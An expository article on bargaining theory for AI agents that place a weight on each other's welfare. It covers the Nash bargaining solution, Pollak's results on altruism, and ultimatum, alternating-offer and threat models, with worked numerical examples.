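# Bargaining and Cooperation Among AI Agents That Value Each Other's Welfare

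## Bargaining problems and agents that value others' welfare

A bargaining problem arises when two parties could both gain from any of several agreements but rank those agreements differently. A buyer and a seller haggling over a price face one, and so do an employer and a trade union. Software increasingly faces them too. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, expect AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) to negotiate service agreements, allocate shared resources and trade information for organisations and users. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it bargains for.

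Economists' mathematical theory of bargaining nearly always assumes that each party cares only about what it receives itself. Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, objected that this treats everyone as an egoist, which is an odd way to describe a family. AI agents need not be egoists, since developers have some say over what an agent pursues. The egoist case comes first here, as a baseline for seeing what changes when agents also value the other side's gains.

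### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two agents can split 100 units of money in any way they both accept, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The amounts they receive, x1 and x2, are their material payoffs. A material payoff is what a party receives in money, resources or task success, before counting any concern for others. The feasible outcomes are all pairs (x1, x2) that add up to 100 or less. The disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal, is (0, 0). A deal's material surplus is the total it adds over that point.

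An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for one party and worse for none. The pair (60, 30) is inefficient because (65, 35) is better for both. But (50, 50), (99, 1) and (100, 0) are all efficient, so efficiency rules out waste but does not determine the split.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to settle the split. He idealised the parties as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He gave each of them a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred prospects and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, and he set the number for "no deal" at zero. He did not model offers and counteroffers. Instead he laid down conditions that a solution should meet:

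- The parties never settle on an outcome when another feasible outcome is better for both (efficiency).
- If the set of feasible utility pairs looks the same with the parties swapped, both get the same utility (symmetry).
- If the parties would pick some agreement from a large set, they still pick it after losing other options from that set (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Multiplying one party's utility numbers by a positive constant makes no difference to the agreement, because the scale was arbitrary to begin with.

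The only rule that meets all four conditions is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the product-maximising point is at (1, 1). If a feasible point had utilities that summed to more than 2, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would also be feasible and have a product above 1, which contradicts the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that treats the parties symmetrically and has one edge on the line u1 + u2 = 2. Efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) from that square, and by independence, the choice stays the same when the points outside the feasible set are removed.

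A self-interested agent tries to maximise only its own material payoff. When two such agents divide 100 units and get nothing without a deal, Nash's bargaining solution predicts the split that maximises the product of their shares, x1·x2. That split is 50/50, where the product is 2,500, compared with 2,400 at 60/40 and 900 at 90/10. More generally, Nash showed that when money measures utility for both sides, each side gains the same amount over its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal. Their totals can still differ. If agent 1 could collect 20 elsewhere, the product becomes (x1 − 20)·x2, which peaks at 60/40, where each side gains 40 of the 80-unit surplus.

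Assumptions other than these axioms also lead to the even split. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that a condition of individual rationality (roughly, that each party accepts only a deal that is better for it than no deal) can replace the efficiency condition without changing the result. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Rubinstein's 1982 model also yields a 50/50 split and adds a model in which each player chooses how tough to be, with greater toughness raising the risk of breakdown. The prediction does require the parties to be alike. In Rasmusen's model, for example, the more risk-averse player gets less.

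Nash's bargaining theory does not require comparing one party's utility with the other's. In his own example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a pen, a knife and other goods without money, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Each gain is measured on its own arbitrary scale, so the figures do not show that Bill did better. An agent that values the other side's gains has to compare them with its own, and for that it needs a common unit such as money.

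### The welfare weight

An altruistic agent is one whose objective rises with another party's material payoff as well as its own. The simplest version for agent 1 is

V1 = x1 + w·x2

where w is the welfare weight: how much one unit of the other party's payoff counts relative to one unit of its own. A weight of 0 is self-interest and a weight of 1 is equal concern. "Valuing" the other's welfare here means having this term in the objective. It implies nothing about feelings.

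Agents that are altruistic in this sense still have plenty to bargain about. When they divide the full 100 units, x2 is 100 − x1, and the objective becomes 100w + (1 − w)·x1, which rises with x1 for any weight below 1. An agent with a weight of 0.5 therefore wants the larger share, as an egoist does, but giving up a unit lowers its objective by only half as much. At a weight of exactly 1, the agent is indifferent among all full divisions, and above 1 it prefers that the other agent get the money.

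The weight also changes the value of not reaching a deal. Suppose again that agent 1 can collect 20 elsewhere while agent 2 gets nothing. If both agents have a weight of 0.5, the disagreement point is (20, 0) in money but (20, 10) in objectives, because agent 2 counts half of agent 1's 20. Anyone who computes gains in objectives has to measure them from (20, 10).

A different notation is common in work on AI agents. Huang and colleagues, following Apt and Schäfer's 2014 work on the "selfishness level" of games, let an agent maximise its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of everyone, itself included. For two agents, that is

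x1 + λ(x1 + x2) = (1 + λ)·[x1 + (λ/(1 + λ))·x2]

The factor (1 + λ) multiplies the whole expression, so it affects neither the ranking of outcomes nor the Nash bargaining solution. Dropping it leaves the welfare-weight form with w = λ/(1 + λ). A λ of 1 gives a weight of 0.5, and a λ of 9 gives a weight of 0.9. Huang and colleagues estimate a λ of at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. That is a weight of at least about 0.80, so the estimate does not mean that the model values others four times as much as itself. The weight approaches 1, or equal concern, as λ grows without limit, but no positive λ gives a weight above 1, so the λ form cannot represent an agent that values the other side's welfare more than its own.

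### When each objective contains the other

So far agent 1 has cared about agent 2's money. It might instead care about how well agent 2 does by agent 2's own lights, and those lights may include concern for agent 1. Then each objective appears inside the other:

U1 = x1 + a·U2

U2 = x2 + b·U1

This looks circular, but it is only a pair of linear equations. Put the second into the first to get U1 = x1 + a·x2 + ab·U1, and collect terms:

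U1 = (x1 + a·x2)/(1 − ab)

U2 = (x2 + b·x1)/(1 − ab)

When a and b are both 0.5 and the agents split 100 evenly, each agent's objective is 75/0.75 = 100, which equals its own 50 plus half of the other's 100.

The denominator, 1 − ab, causes problems when ab reaches 1 or more. If agent 1 gets one more unit, its objective rises by 1, which raises agent 2's by b, which raises agent 1's by a further ab, and so on. Agent 1's total gain is 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ab) as long as ab is below 1. At a = b = 0.9 the sum is already above 5. At a = b = 1 the equations have no solution, because an even split would require U1 = 50 + U2 and U2 = 50 + U1, hence 0 = 100. At a = b = 2 the solution is U1 = −(x1 + 2·x2)/3, which Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call absurd because two agents that like money and each other would both be better off with less money. They quote Pearce's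 explanation from 1983, in which taking one unit from agent 1 lowers its objective by 1, which lowers agent 2's by 2, which lowers agent 1's by another 4, and so on without converging.

In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) restrict the product of the two parties' coefficients of concern, so one party's concern can be very strong if the other's is weak enough. For example, coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 are allowed because their product is 0.75.

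In the solution, 1/(1 − ab) is only a positive scale factor, so agent 1 ranks outcomes by x1 + a·x2, as if it cared about agent 2's money with a welfare weight of a. Agent 2's attitude towards agent 1 does not affect this ranking. For two agents with linear objectives, it therefore makes no practical difference whether they care about each other's payoffs or each other's objectives.

If three agents each put a coefficient of 0.25 on each of the other two agents' objectives, solving the system gives a weight of 1/3 on each other agent's payoff, because agent 1 now also counts agent 2's concern for agent 3. The coefficient must also stay below 0.5, compared with 1 for two equally concerned agents. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) works out when systems of this kind, of any size, yield a unique utility function over allocations. It uses the theory of dominant-diagonal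 matrices, which here requires that, after a suitable rescaling, each agent's concern for all the others adds up to less than 1.

Ray and Vohra also proved that if parties affect one another only through their objectives, and the system is well behaved, then every Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no party gains by deviating alone) is Pareto efficient. This holds whether the parties love or hate one another. The theorem does not cover the case of dividing 100 units, so it does not rule out bargaining failure between altruists there. Heifetz and colleagues trace the known inefficient examples to links that bypass the objectives, including shared limits on what is feasible. A fixed sum is such a limit, because agent 2 cannot have any unit that agent 1 takes.

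### Pure and impure altruism

An agent with the objective x1 + w·x2 is a pure altruist. It values the other side's payoff regardless of how that payoff came about. Much human giving seems to work differently. Huang and colleagues cite Andreoni's 1990 theory of "warm-glow giving" among earlier models of prosocial behaviour. It describes impure altruism, in which people value their own act of giving as well as the other party's resulting welfare.

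Agents that value the counterpart's welfare and agents that value conceding can prefer different routes to the same deal. Two agents, each with a welfare weight of 0.5, could agree on 50/50 at once, or each could open by demanding 70 and then concede 20. To a pure altruist, both routes are worth 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. If each agent's objective also includes a bonus of 0.1 for every unit it concedes, the slower route is worth 77, and both agents prefer to haggle their way to a split they could have had immediately. A developer who wants an agent to care about the counterpart's result, but rewards it for making concessions, risks creating a similar preference.

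### Two yardsticks of efficiency

Suppose haggling reduces each side's material payoff by one unit, so the slow route ends at (49, 49). Each impure altruist still values it at 49 + 24.5 + 2 = 75.5, against 75 for the immediate deal. The slow route is therefore better for both agents by their own objectives but worse for both principals in material payoffs. Whether the agents bargained efficiently depends on the measure, so claims about efficiency in this subject are unclear unless they specify which one they use.

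For pure altruists with positive weights, any outcome that is efficient in objectives is also efficient in material payoffs, because an alternative that gave one party more money and the other no less would raise both objectives. But an outcome can be materially efficient without being efficient in objectives. Suppose the only possible deals pay (100, 0) and (60, 90), with no side payments. Both are materially efficient, since agent 1 loses 40 units by moving to the second. With weights of 0.5, though, the objectives are (100, 50) under the first deal and (105, 120) under the second, so both agents prefer the second. Altruism can therefore shrink the set of possible cooperative solutions, as Pollak argues. In the plain division of 100 units, the set does not shrink while both weights are below 1, because every unit one agent gains still lowers the other's objective.

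Comparing benefits measured by the agents' objectives with costs measured in the principals' money leads to bad decisions. For example, two agents that each give the other's principal a weight of 0.5 might consider a shared tool that costs 100 and saves each principal 45. Each agent values the tool's benefits at 45 plus half of the other principal's 45, or 67.5. These values sum to 135, so the tool appears to be worth buying. But if the principals split the bill, each loses 5, and each agent's objective falls by 7.5. The sum includes each agent's concern for the other principal's benefit but omits its concern for the other principal's share of the bill.

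### Where an artificial agent's objective comes from

The discussion so far takes an agent's objective as given. In practice developers try to instil it, most directly by stating it in the agent's instructions. Huang and colleagues used a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model, to tell some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, which corresponds to a welfare weight of 1. They suggest that training could embed such concern more deeply by changing the model's internal parameters (also called "weights", but unrelated to welfare weights). Neither method guarantees that the agent's choices match the intended formula. A welfare weight estimated from behaviour summarises the agent's choices and may differ from the weight the developer intended.

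Reward design is another way to get agents to cooperate. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) studied learning agents alongside a separate planning agent that watches their actions and gives them extra rewards or penalties to steer them towards cooperation. An agent that cooperates because of these incentives is still self-interested rather than altruistic, since only its payoffs have changed. In some of Baumann's games, cooperation continued after the incentives stopped, while in others it needed continuing intervention. Even where cooperation lasts, it may be only because each agent benefits from cooperating once the other does too.

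An agent described as valuing the other's welfare could value either the other agent's score or the payoff of the party that agent represents. Suppose a supplier's sales agent earns 10 points for every contract it closes, and the proposed contract would lose the supplier 5 units of money. A buyer's agent that values the sales agent's score has a reason to sign, while one that values the supplier's payoff has a reason to refuse or to offer a higher price.

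This matters to the buyer too. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone acting on another's behalf has different interests from theirs, and Baumann treats this as a special case of designing rules and incentives. When an agent with a positive welfare weight bargains for a principal who cares only about money, their interests inherently differ.

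## How concern for the other side changes the agreed split

When two self-interested agents divide 100 units, every full division is efficient, from (100, 0) to (0, 100). Concern for the other side can make some of those divisions inefficient, and it can change which of the rest the agents choose. Pollak has a general result about which divisions altruism rules out. Predicting the division the agents choose requires more specific assumptions. If they have welfare weights, it can be calculated briefly using the Nash bargaining solution.

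### The divisions that altruism rules out

Pollak's example is a married couple dividing a fixed quantity of a good, which is the same problem as dividing 100 units. He uses cooperative bargaining models, of which Nash's is the best known. These models set conditions that an agreement should meet, but don't describe the offers and replies that lead to it. They all require the agreement to be Pareto efficient, which here means that no other split would serve one party's objective better without serving the other's worse.

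Pollak finds that a division can be the outcome of such a model, for at least one disagreement point, exactly when it is efficient. An early version of the paper, Pollak's *Bargaining with Altruism* (2022), explains why. The models rule out inefficient divisions. Any efficient division can be the outcome if we make it the disagreement point, because any move away from it would then hurt one of the parties, who would refuse. The argument doesn't depend on Nash's product, so it also covers rival rules such as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could hope to gain.

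We can therefore work out how altruism changes the possible outcomes from how it changes which divisions are efficient. Suppose agent 1 would keep 70 and give away 30 if it could decide alone, while agent 2 is self-interested. Both prefer (70, 30) to (90, 10), agent 1 because (70, 30) is its favourite division and agent 2 because it gets 30 instead of 10. So (90, 10) is inefficient, and so is every other division that gives agent 1 more than 70.

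Divisions that give 70 or less to agent 1 remain possible, because giving agent 1 more would hurt agent 2, and giving it less would take it further from its favourite division. The range of agent 1's possible payoffs therefore shrinks from 0–100 to 0–70.

This proof assumes that an agent likes a division less the further it is from the agent's favourite. Pollak ensures this by assuming that altruists have strictly quasi-concave preferences, which means that an altruist that is indifferent between two allocations strictly prefers any mixture of them. Such an agent's objective rises to a single peak and then falls along the line of full divisions.

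If both agents are altruists who would each give away 30, agent 1's favourite division is (70, 30) and agent 2's is (30, 70). Both want agent 1 to have less if it has more than 70, and more if it has less than 30. Between 30 and 70, each agent wants a larger share for itself, so any change makes one of them worse off. The efficient divisions are therefore those that give agent 1 between 30 and 70.

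Altruism rules out some divisions and makes no new ones possible. Self-interested agents could already reach every full division from some disagreement point, and leaving money undivided is still inefficient for altruists because both agents' objectives rise with either agent's payoff. From a particular disagreement point, however, altruists may well settle on a division that self-interested agents would not have reached from there.

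In these examples, each agent receives at least as much as the other would choose to give it. Pollak uses altruism to explain why spouses with little bargaining power often do better than egoistic models predict. He motivates the model with the history of married women in England and the United States before the Married Women's Property Acts of the 19th century, when they could not own property, had no right to their own earnings, and faced child custody laws that favoured fathers. He does not test altruism against other explanations, such as social norms.

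### A worked example

Pollak illustrates the theorem with Cobb-Douglas preferences, which multiply the two payoffs after raising each to a power. For an agent 1 that would give away 30 per cent, the objective is

U1 = x1^0.7 · x2^0.3

and for a matching agent 2 it is U2 = x2^0.7 · x1^0.3. The exponent on the other agent's payoff is the share the agent would hand over if it decided alone. Some divisions that favour agent 1 have these values:

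| Division | Agent 1's objective | Agent 2's objective |
|---|---|---|
| (90, 10) | 46.6 | 19.3 |
| (80, 20) | 52.8 | 30.3 |
| (70, 30) | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| (60, 40) | 53.1 | 45.2 |

Both agents' objectives rise as the split moves from (90, 10) to (70, 30). Beyond that point, agent 1's objective falls while agent 2's keeps rising, so the two have something to bargain about.

If the agents began with 90 and 10 already in hand, agent 1 would voluntarily transfer 20 to agent 2. The economist Gary Becker, whose work on altruism in families Pollak discusses, modelled such transfers. In his model, the altruist stops giving at the split it likes best, here (70, 30). In a cooperative bargaining model, it may have to give more. With (90, 10) as the disagreement point and the objectives above, the Nash product peaks at about (62, 38), because agent 2 also has a say in how they divide the gain from leaving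 (90, 10).

Pollak shows that altruism adds no solutions when the parties divide a fixed sum, and he extends the theorem to couples who also buy something they share, such as a child's schooling. Suppose the agents spend 40 of their 100 units on a shared good and each would give away 30 per cent of whatever is left. Agent 1's share of the remaining 60 then lies between 18 and 42. The proof holds spending on the shared good fixed, so it does not rule out that some allocations become efficient because concern for the other side changes how much the agents want to spend.

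### When each wants the other to take more

If both agents would give away 50, both like (50, 50) best, and it is the only efficient division. Pollak calls this "super altruism". If both would give away 60, agent 1 likes (40, 60) best and agent 2 likes (60, 40) best, so at (50, 50) each wants the other to take more. Becker calls this case excessive altruism, and Pollak calls the usual case, in which each agent wants more for itself, ordinary altruism.

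| Each agent would give away | Agent 1's payoff in efficient divisions | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | each wants more for itself |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | each wants more for itself |
| 50 | 50 | nothing |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | each wants the other to have more |
| 90 | 10 to 90 | each wants the other to have more |

As the agents become more altruistic, the range of splits they could argue over narrows until their gifts to each other add up to 100, and then widens again.

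Excessive altruism is a property of a pair of agents, because it depends on the sum of their gifts. If agent 1 would give away 70 but agent 2 would give away only 10, their favourite splits are (30, 70) and (10, 90). Both want agent 2 to have most of the money, but they still disagree in the ordinary way, since agent 1 wants 30 for itself and agent 2 wants it to have 10. Pollak thinks excessive altruism has little practical importance among people, and his example of it is O. Henry's short story "The Gift of the Magi".

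Bergstrom (1989), in *Love and Spaghetti, the Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, posed a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Their altruism is excessive if the shares they want to give each other add up to more than the whole dish. A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong their love would have to be for this to happen. Suppose each person's enjoyment is the square root of the amount they eat, and Romeo maximises his own enjoyment plus *a* times Juliet's. He would then want to give her a²/(1 + a²) of the spaghetti, which is 20 per cent if *a* is 0.5 and 69 per cent if *a* is 1.5. If Juliet gives Romeo's enjoyment a weight of *b*, their altruism is excessive exactly when ab is greater than 1.

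The product ab also appeared when each agent's objective contained the other's. If Romeo cares about Juliet's whole objective, including her concern for him, the two equations are well behaved only when ab is below 1. In this example, concern for each other's objectives therefore cannot produce excessive altruism without also producing the absurd results that Ray and Vohra described; excessive altruism needs strong weights directly on the other's enjoyment.

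### The Nash split with welfare weights

Pollak's theorem gives a range. To get a single division, take agents with the linear objectives V1 = x1 + a·x2 and V2 = x2 + b·x1, where both welfare weights are below 1 and neither agent gets anything without a deal. Let s be agent 1's share of the total. Measured in units of the total, the agents' gains from a deal are

agent 1: s + a(1 − s) = a + (1 − a)s

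agent 2: (1 − s) + b·s = 1 − (1 − b)s

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains. Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

(1 − a)[1 − (1 − b)s] = (1 − b)[a + (1 − a)s]

and solving for s gives

s = ½ · [1/(1 − b) − a/(1 − a)]

The product is a downward-opening parabola, so this is its maximum. If the formula gives a number above 1 or below 0, the solution is the nearest feasible share, 1 or 0.

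When the weights are equal, the bracket is 1 and the split is 50/50, as symmetry requires. When agent 1 is self-interested and agent 2 has a weight of 0.25, the formula gives agent 1 two-thirds. We can check this by computing the product of the gains at several splits. At (50, 50) the gains are 50 and 62.5, so the product is 3,125. The product rises to 3,300 at (60, 40) and 3,333 at (66.7, 33.3), then falls to 3,325 at (70, 30).

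| Agent 1's weight | Agent 2's weight | Nash split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 / 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 / 50 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 66.7 / 33.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 83.3 / 16.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 60 / 40 |

In the fifth row, an agent that counts the other's payoff at half its own gets nothing against a self-interested counterpart, so a principal who cares only about money has a reason to avoid such an agent. Small differences in weight also matter more when both weights are high. With weights of 0.80 and 0.82, the less altruistic agent gets about 78%, and with 0.80 and 0.84 it gets everything.

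Agent 1 in the last row is spiteful, losing a quarter of a unit for every unit agent 2 receives, and it gets 60. Bolle and Otto, in *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, also report that spiteful players get more than egoists in Nash bargaining. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, find that when players make alternating offers, a player's share likewise falls as it becomes more altruistic and rises as the other player does.

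### Why the altruist concedes

The altruist gets less because it has more to lose if bargaining breaks down, not because it likes to give. An agent with a weight of 0.25 would keep all 100 if it could decide alone.

At (50, 50), a self-interested agent 1 would lose 50 if the talks failed. Agent 2, which gives agent 1's payoff a weight of 0.25, would lose its own 50 plus a quarter of agent 1's 50, or 62.5 in all. Moving one unit from agent 2 to agent 1 raises agent 1's gain by 2 per cent and lowers agent 2's by only 1.2 per cent, so the Nash product rises. The two percentages are equal, at 1.5 per cent, when agent 1 has 66.7.

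One might object that the welfare weight has only changed the scale of agent 2's objective, and the Nash solution ignores changes of scale. For full divisions of 100 units, agent 2's objective is indeed

V2 = 25 + 0.75·x2

which is just its own payoff multiplied by 0.75 with 25 added. If every outcome followed this formula, including breakdown, the 25 would cancel out of the gain and the split would stay at 50/50. But breakdown is worth 0 to agent 2, since nobody receives the 100 units. Agent 2 therefore gains 25 from reaching any full agreement at all, however small its own share. That extra gain is what moves the split.

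The same reasoning works for other disagreement points. An agent's gain from a deal is (1 − w) times its own material gain plus w times the whole material surplus, so the formula for s describes how the agents divide the surplus. If agent 1 could collect 20 elsewhere, the surplus would be 80. If agent 1 were self-interested and agent 2 put a weight of 0.25 on agent 1's welfare, agent 1 would get its 20 plus two-thirds of the surplus, or 73.3 in total. It would get 60 if both were self-interested.

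Bolle and Otto also describe the altruist's position using a "psychological outside option", the share at which a player is indifferent between a deal and no deal. If both players get nothing without a deal, this share is −w/(1 − w) of the total. With a total of 100 and a weight of 0.25, it is −33.3, so agent 2 would pay up to 33.3 for agent 1 to receive 133.3. A self-interested agent 1 is indifferent at 0. The midpoint between 0 and 133.3 is 66.7, which is again the Nash split. Because the objectives are linear, the Nash product always peaks at this midpoint, as long as the midpoint is feasible.

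### What a split reveals about the weights

The formula predicts the split from the weight each agent gives the other's welfare, but it is hard to infer those weights from the split. An even split fits two self-interested agents and any other pair with equal weights. An uneven split does not identify the weights either.

Bolle and Otto discuss an experiment with human subjects that shows the difficulty. In 2013 Anbarci and Feltovich had pairs bargain over a sum of money. The experimenters randomly drew what each player would receive if the pair reached no deal, between 25 and 45 per cent of the sum for the advantaged player and between 5 and 25 per cent for the other. Nash's solution for egoists gives the advantaged players 60 per cent on average, but they received 57.5 per cent when the sum was smaller and 56.9 per cent when it was larger.

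Under the formula above, a welfare weight of about 0.09 in the advantaged player would explain the 57.5 per cent if the other player were self-interested. A spiteful weight of about −0.11 in the disadvantaged player would also explain it if the advantaged player were self-interested. Anbarci and Feltovich attributed their results to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Bolle and Otto favour spite as the explanation, and suggest that people adopt different attitudes in strong and weak positions. If attitudes do differ in this way, a weight estimated in one bargaining position may not apply in another.

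### Why the range stays at 0–100 for linear objectives

With a weight of 0.25, the altruist's share fell from 50 to 33.3, yet every division remained efficient. Agents with linear objectives and weights below 1 each want all 100 for themselves, so they never both want to change a division. This is consistent with Pollak, whose assumption of strict quasi-concavity excludes linear altruists because an agent with a linear objective that is indifferent between two allocations is also indifferent between them and any mixture of the two.

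Even with curved preferences, the range shrinks only if at least one agent would give something away when deciding alone. An altruist might still keep everything because it values the last unit it keeps more than the first unit it would give away. Cobb-Douglas altruists would always give something away, because their objective is zero whenever the other agent has nothing.

Linear objectives can produce an extreme version of Pollak's result when one agent's weight is below 1 and the other's is above 1. If agent 1's weight is 0.5 and agent 2's is 1.5, both want agent 1 to have everything, so (100, 0) is the only efficient division. If both weights are above 1, every full division is efficient again, but each agent wants the other to have the money.

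### What the theorem leaves open

Pollak uses only ordinal preferences, meaning how each party ranks the possible allocations. This lets him treat all disagreement points and all cooperative bargaining rules at once, but it also means he cannot say which division the parties will choose. Nash's solution also needs utility numbers that represent attitudes to risk, and many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking.

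In the earlier example of two Cobb-Douglas altruists who would each give away 30, the Nash product with a disagreement point of zero is x1·x2, so the Nash split is 50/50. Replacing agent 1's objective with its square root makes agent 1 more risk-averse but leaves its ranking of certain outcomes unchanged. The efficient range is still 30 to 70, but the Nash product becomes x1^0.65 · x2^0.85, and agent 1's payoff drops to 43.3. Pollak's theorem rules out a payoff of 80 for agent 1 in both cases, but it allows either 50 or 43.3.

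The theorem also assumes that the parties reach an efficient agreement. If two of these altruists ended up at (90, 10), we could infer from the theorem that they had missed a division both preferred, but not how they missed it. Compton and Pollak, in *The Demand for Grandchildren*, point out that assuming efficiency means assuming that bargaining takes little time or effort, which becomes doubtful as more relatives take part. They expect family economics to eventually need noncooperative models, which specify the moves each party can make.

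## Offers, refusals and threats

The usual solution to a noncooperative bargaining model is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a plan for each player that remains in its interest at every point the game could reach. This rules out empty threats. An agent can announce that it will refuse any offer below 90, but if it would be worse off refusing an offer of 50, the other agent can ignore the announcement. Altruism changes which refusals and threats an agent would carry out.

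### A single offer

The simplest model is the ultimatum game, the first of three presented in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers* (Battigalli, 2023). One agent proposes a division, the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal ends the talks. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and without a deal the proposer can get 20 elsewhere and the responder 40. A self-interested responder accepts 40 or more, so a self-interested proposer offers 40 and keeps 60.

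Now give the responder a welfare weight of 0.25. Refusing is worth 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 45 to it. Accepting an offer of y is worth

y + 0.25(100 − y) = 25 + 0.75y

which reaches 45 when y is about 26.7. The responder therefore accepts 26.7, which is 13.3 less than it could get by walking away. We can check this from the other side: the proposer ends up with 73.3, a gain of 53.3 over its outside option, and a quarter of 53.3 is 13.3.

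Bargaining models usually predict that no party ends up materially worse off than it would have been without a deal, because it could have refused. An altruistic agent also refuses deals that leave it worse off by its own objective, but it may accept one that lowers its material payoff. Here the responder's principal loses 13.3, although the deal raises the total material payoff from 60 to 100. The total rises because an agent that puts a weight below 1 on the other side's payoff gives up a unit only if the other side gains more than a unit.

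An altruistic proposer doesn't necessarily prevent this. A proposer with a linear objective and a weight below 1 still wants every unit it can get, so two agents with weights of 0.25 also end at 73.3 and 26.7. A Cobb-Douglas proposer that likes (70, 30) best would offer 30 even though it could demand more. A responder with the same weights would accept although 30 is 10 less than its outside option, because it values the deal at 38.7 and walking away at 32.5.

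The result also does not depend on one side making the only offer. With the same outside options, the Nash split between a self-interested agent and one that gives the other's welfare a weight of 0.6 is 70/30.

### Alternating offers

Suppose two agents with no outside option play Rubinstein's 1982 game. An agent that refuses an offer can make the next one, and this continues until one of them accepts. A unit received one round later is worth only d units now, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

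A two-round version shows how to solve such games by working backwards. In the second round, the second agent makes the final offer and demands all 100. The first agent accepts because refusing would also leave it with nothing. With d at 0.9, getting 100 in the second round is worth 90 to the second agent in the first. A self-interested second agent must therefore get 90 to agree in the first round, which leaves 10 for the first agent. If the second agent instead gives the first agent's payoff a weight of 0.25, it accepts 86.7, because 86.7 plus a quarter of the remaining 13.3 is 90.

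Without a final round there is no obvious place to start. Battigalli uses the two-round game to find a candidate solution, then checks that no player could gain by departing from it once and returning to it afterwards. The same method works for altruists. Let a be the first proposer's weight and b the responder's. Let x be the share of the total that the first agent keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the second agent keeps when it proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other agent indifferent between accepting and waiting a round to propose:

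(1 − x) + b·x = d·[y + b(1 − y)]

(1 − y) + a·y = d·[x + a(1 − x)]

Solving the pair for x gives

x = [1/(1 − b) − d·a/(1 − a)]/(1 + d)

In Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + d) when both agents are self-interested, where d is the discount factor per round. When d is 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6 of 100 units. If each agent also places a weight of 0.25 on the other's welfare, the first proposer gets 54.4.

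We can check the second figure by comparing the responder's options. Accepting gives it 45.6 plus a quarter of 54.4, or 59.2. Refusing lets it propose in the next round and get 54.4 plus a quarter of 45.6, or 65.8. Discounted by 0.9 for the delay, that is also 59.2, so it gains nothing by refusing. If the proposer demanded more, the responder would refuse, and the proposer would become the responder in the next round. That position is worth 0.9 × 59.2 = 53.3 to the proposer, less than the 65.8 it would have got by demanding 54.4.

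Altruism helps the first proposer because it makes the responder readier to pay for a quick deal. Delay lowers the value of both agents' payoffs, and a responder with a weight of 0.25 loses only 0.75 from its objective for each unit it concedes. The advantage grows quickly at high weights:

| Weight of both agents | First proposer's payoff at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6 |
| 0.25 | 54.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.9 |
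| 0.8 | 73.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

In the last row, the weight equals the discount factor, so the responder values the other agent getting 100 now as much as getting 100 itself a round later. It therefore accepts an offer of zero.

As d approaches 1, the formula approaches the Nash split. At d = 0.99 and weights of 0.25, the first proposer gets 50.4. Agents that exchange offers within seconds would have a d very close to 1 if time were all they lost by delaying, so it would matter little which went first, but unequal weights would still affect the split. At d = 0.9, a self-interested agent facing one with a weight of 0.25 gets 70.2 if it proposes first and 63.2 if it proposes second. The Nash split gives it 66.7.

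All these deals happen in the first round. Waiting wastes value, so the proposer can offer the responder what waiting is worth to it and keep the value that delay would have wasted. Feng and colleagues also construct an equilibrium with immediate agreement for altruistic and spiteful players. They prove that it is the only equilibrium with no delay and with strategies that stay the same over time, but there could still be other equilibria in which agreement comes late. Immediate agreement also depends on the agents knowing each other's weights and discount factors.

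### Threats against the other side

Suppose an agent threatens to harm its counterpart unless it gets better terms. Carrying out the threat would reduce the agent's own payoff by c and the counterpart's by H. A self-interested agent would lose c, but an agent that places weight w on its counterpart's welfare would lose c + wH. Say c is 2, H is 40, and a reputation for toughness is worth 8 in later deals. The self-interested agent would carry out the threat, because it would gain 8 and lose 2. An agent with a weight of 0.25 would lose 12, so it would not carry out the threat, and the counterpart can refuse its demand.

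This protection disappears if the agent can bind itself in advance. In 1953 Nash extended his bargaining theory to parties that try to improve their bargaining position by choosing what they will do if talks fail. Treutlein reviews this theory in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of how distant agents that cannot communicate might still cooperate. He shows that the bargaining outcome can be worse than a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

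For example, suppose two self-interested agents can share 100 units if they agree, but would get 20 and 48 if each acted for itself. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 36 and 64. If agent 1 commits to a destructive action that would leave them with 10 and 0 if they fail to agree, the split becomes 55 and 45. Agent 2 then gets less than the 48 it would have had without bargaining.

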